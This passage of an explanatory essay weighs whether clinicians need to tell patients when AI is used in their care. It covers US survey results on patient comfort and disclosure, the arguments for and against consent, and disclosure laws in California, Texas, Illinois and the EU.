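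In Pew's June 2026 survey, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Nearly half didn't know whether anyone had used it in their care (Mukherjee 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*), and 53% felt they had little or no control over its use (Gleeson 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

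The main argument for telling patients each time a doctor uses AI is that they have a right to decide about their own bodies and private information, and can't object to something they don't know about. Disclosure can also improve care. For example, a patient who knows an LLM suggested a drug may mention an old reaction that isn't in the record. If patients find out later, from a lawsuit or a mistake in a note, they may wonder what else the doctor didn't tell them.

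One argument against telling patients about AI tools is that doctors don't announce every textbook, calculator or colleague they consult. A hospital patient may encounter half a dozen AI tools in a week, and could come to ignore the notices as nurses ignore alerts. A patient also learns very little from "We use AI" without the tool's error rate, and a hospital might treat the patient's signature as a substitute for testing the tool. If explaining took 30 seconds per visit, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would spend 15 minutes on it, more than the 12 minutes Nabla would save her.

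Asking patients for permission each time makes most sense when they can refuse without losing care, as with a recording, or when no clinician will review the result, as with some eye exams. It makes less sense for a sepsis score that runs on every inpatient. A patient who refused the score would lose whatever protection it offers, so a general notice and honest answers to questions seem enough.

Laws differ on how much a clinician must tell patients:

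- **California:** Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health must say so and explain how to reach a person. They don't have to if a licensed clinician has reviewed the message.
- **Texas:** Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients and also review the records it creates. A second law, in force since January 2026, covers AI in treatment more broadly and allows later disclosure in emergencies.
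- **Illinois:** Therapists need a patient's written consent before they use AI to help record or transcribe a session.
- **European Union:** The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. From December 2027, hospitals must also tell patients when certain listed high-risk systems, such as emergency triage software, help make decisions about them. This second duty doesn't cover most AI medical devices.

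About a dozen US states also require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it, and these laws affect AI scribes even if they don't mention AI.

California does not require disclosure of AI use in a message if a clinician has reviewed it, while Texas requires both review and disclosure when AI is used for diagnosis. California's exemption is reasonable only if reviewers catch most errors, and trials in which doctors had the final say give little reason to assume they do.

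### How comfortable patients are, and how comfortable doctors think they are

In a Gallup survey published in November 2026, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who said they were (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*).

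The 36% figure in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) is clinicians' guess about their patients' comfort, not a measure of their own, so it does not support the headline's comparison. It shows that clinicians underestimate patients' comfort, which could make clinicians reluctant to mention a tool that many patients would accept.

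Other surveys make the public look much warier:

| Survey of US adults | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, November 2026 | AI makes decisions that a clinician can review and override | About 56% comfortable |
| Pew, June 2026 | Provider relies on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable |
| Handler and colleagues, October 2026 | Doctor uses AI | About 25% comfortable |

The Pew figure comes from *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), and the last row comes from *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The wording probably explains part of the difference. Gallup's question described a clinician who could overrule the AI, while people may assume that a provider who "relies on" AI has stopped checking it. The surveys also used different samples, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the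 difference comes from the promise of oversight. A survey could measure that by randomly assigning people to one of the two wordings.

In the Pew survey, 47% also thought AI would make relationships between patients and doctors worse, while 10% thought it would make them better (Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). By contrast, patients who had used PreA rated their doctors as more attentive than other patients did, even though their visits were shorter. But they were rating one visit in a busy Chinese hospital, where an ordinary consultation lasted less than five minutes. Americans used to longer visits might react differently.

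To provide the oversight that patients want, clinicians also need to know how a tool fails. Yesil reports that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it.
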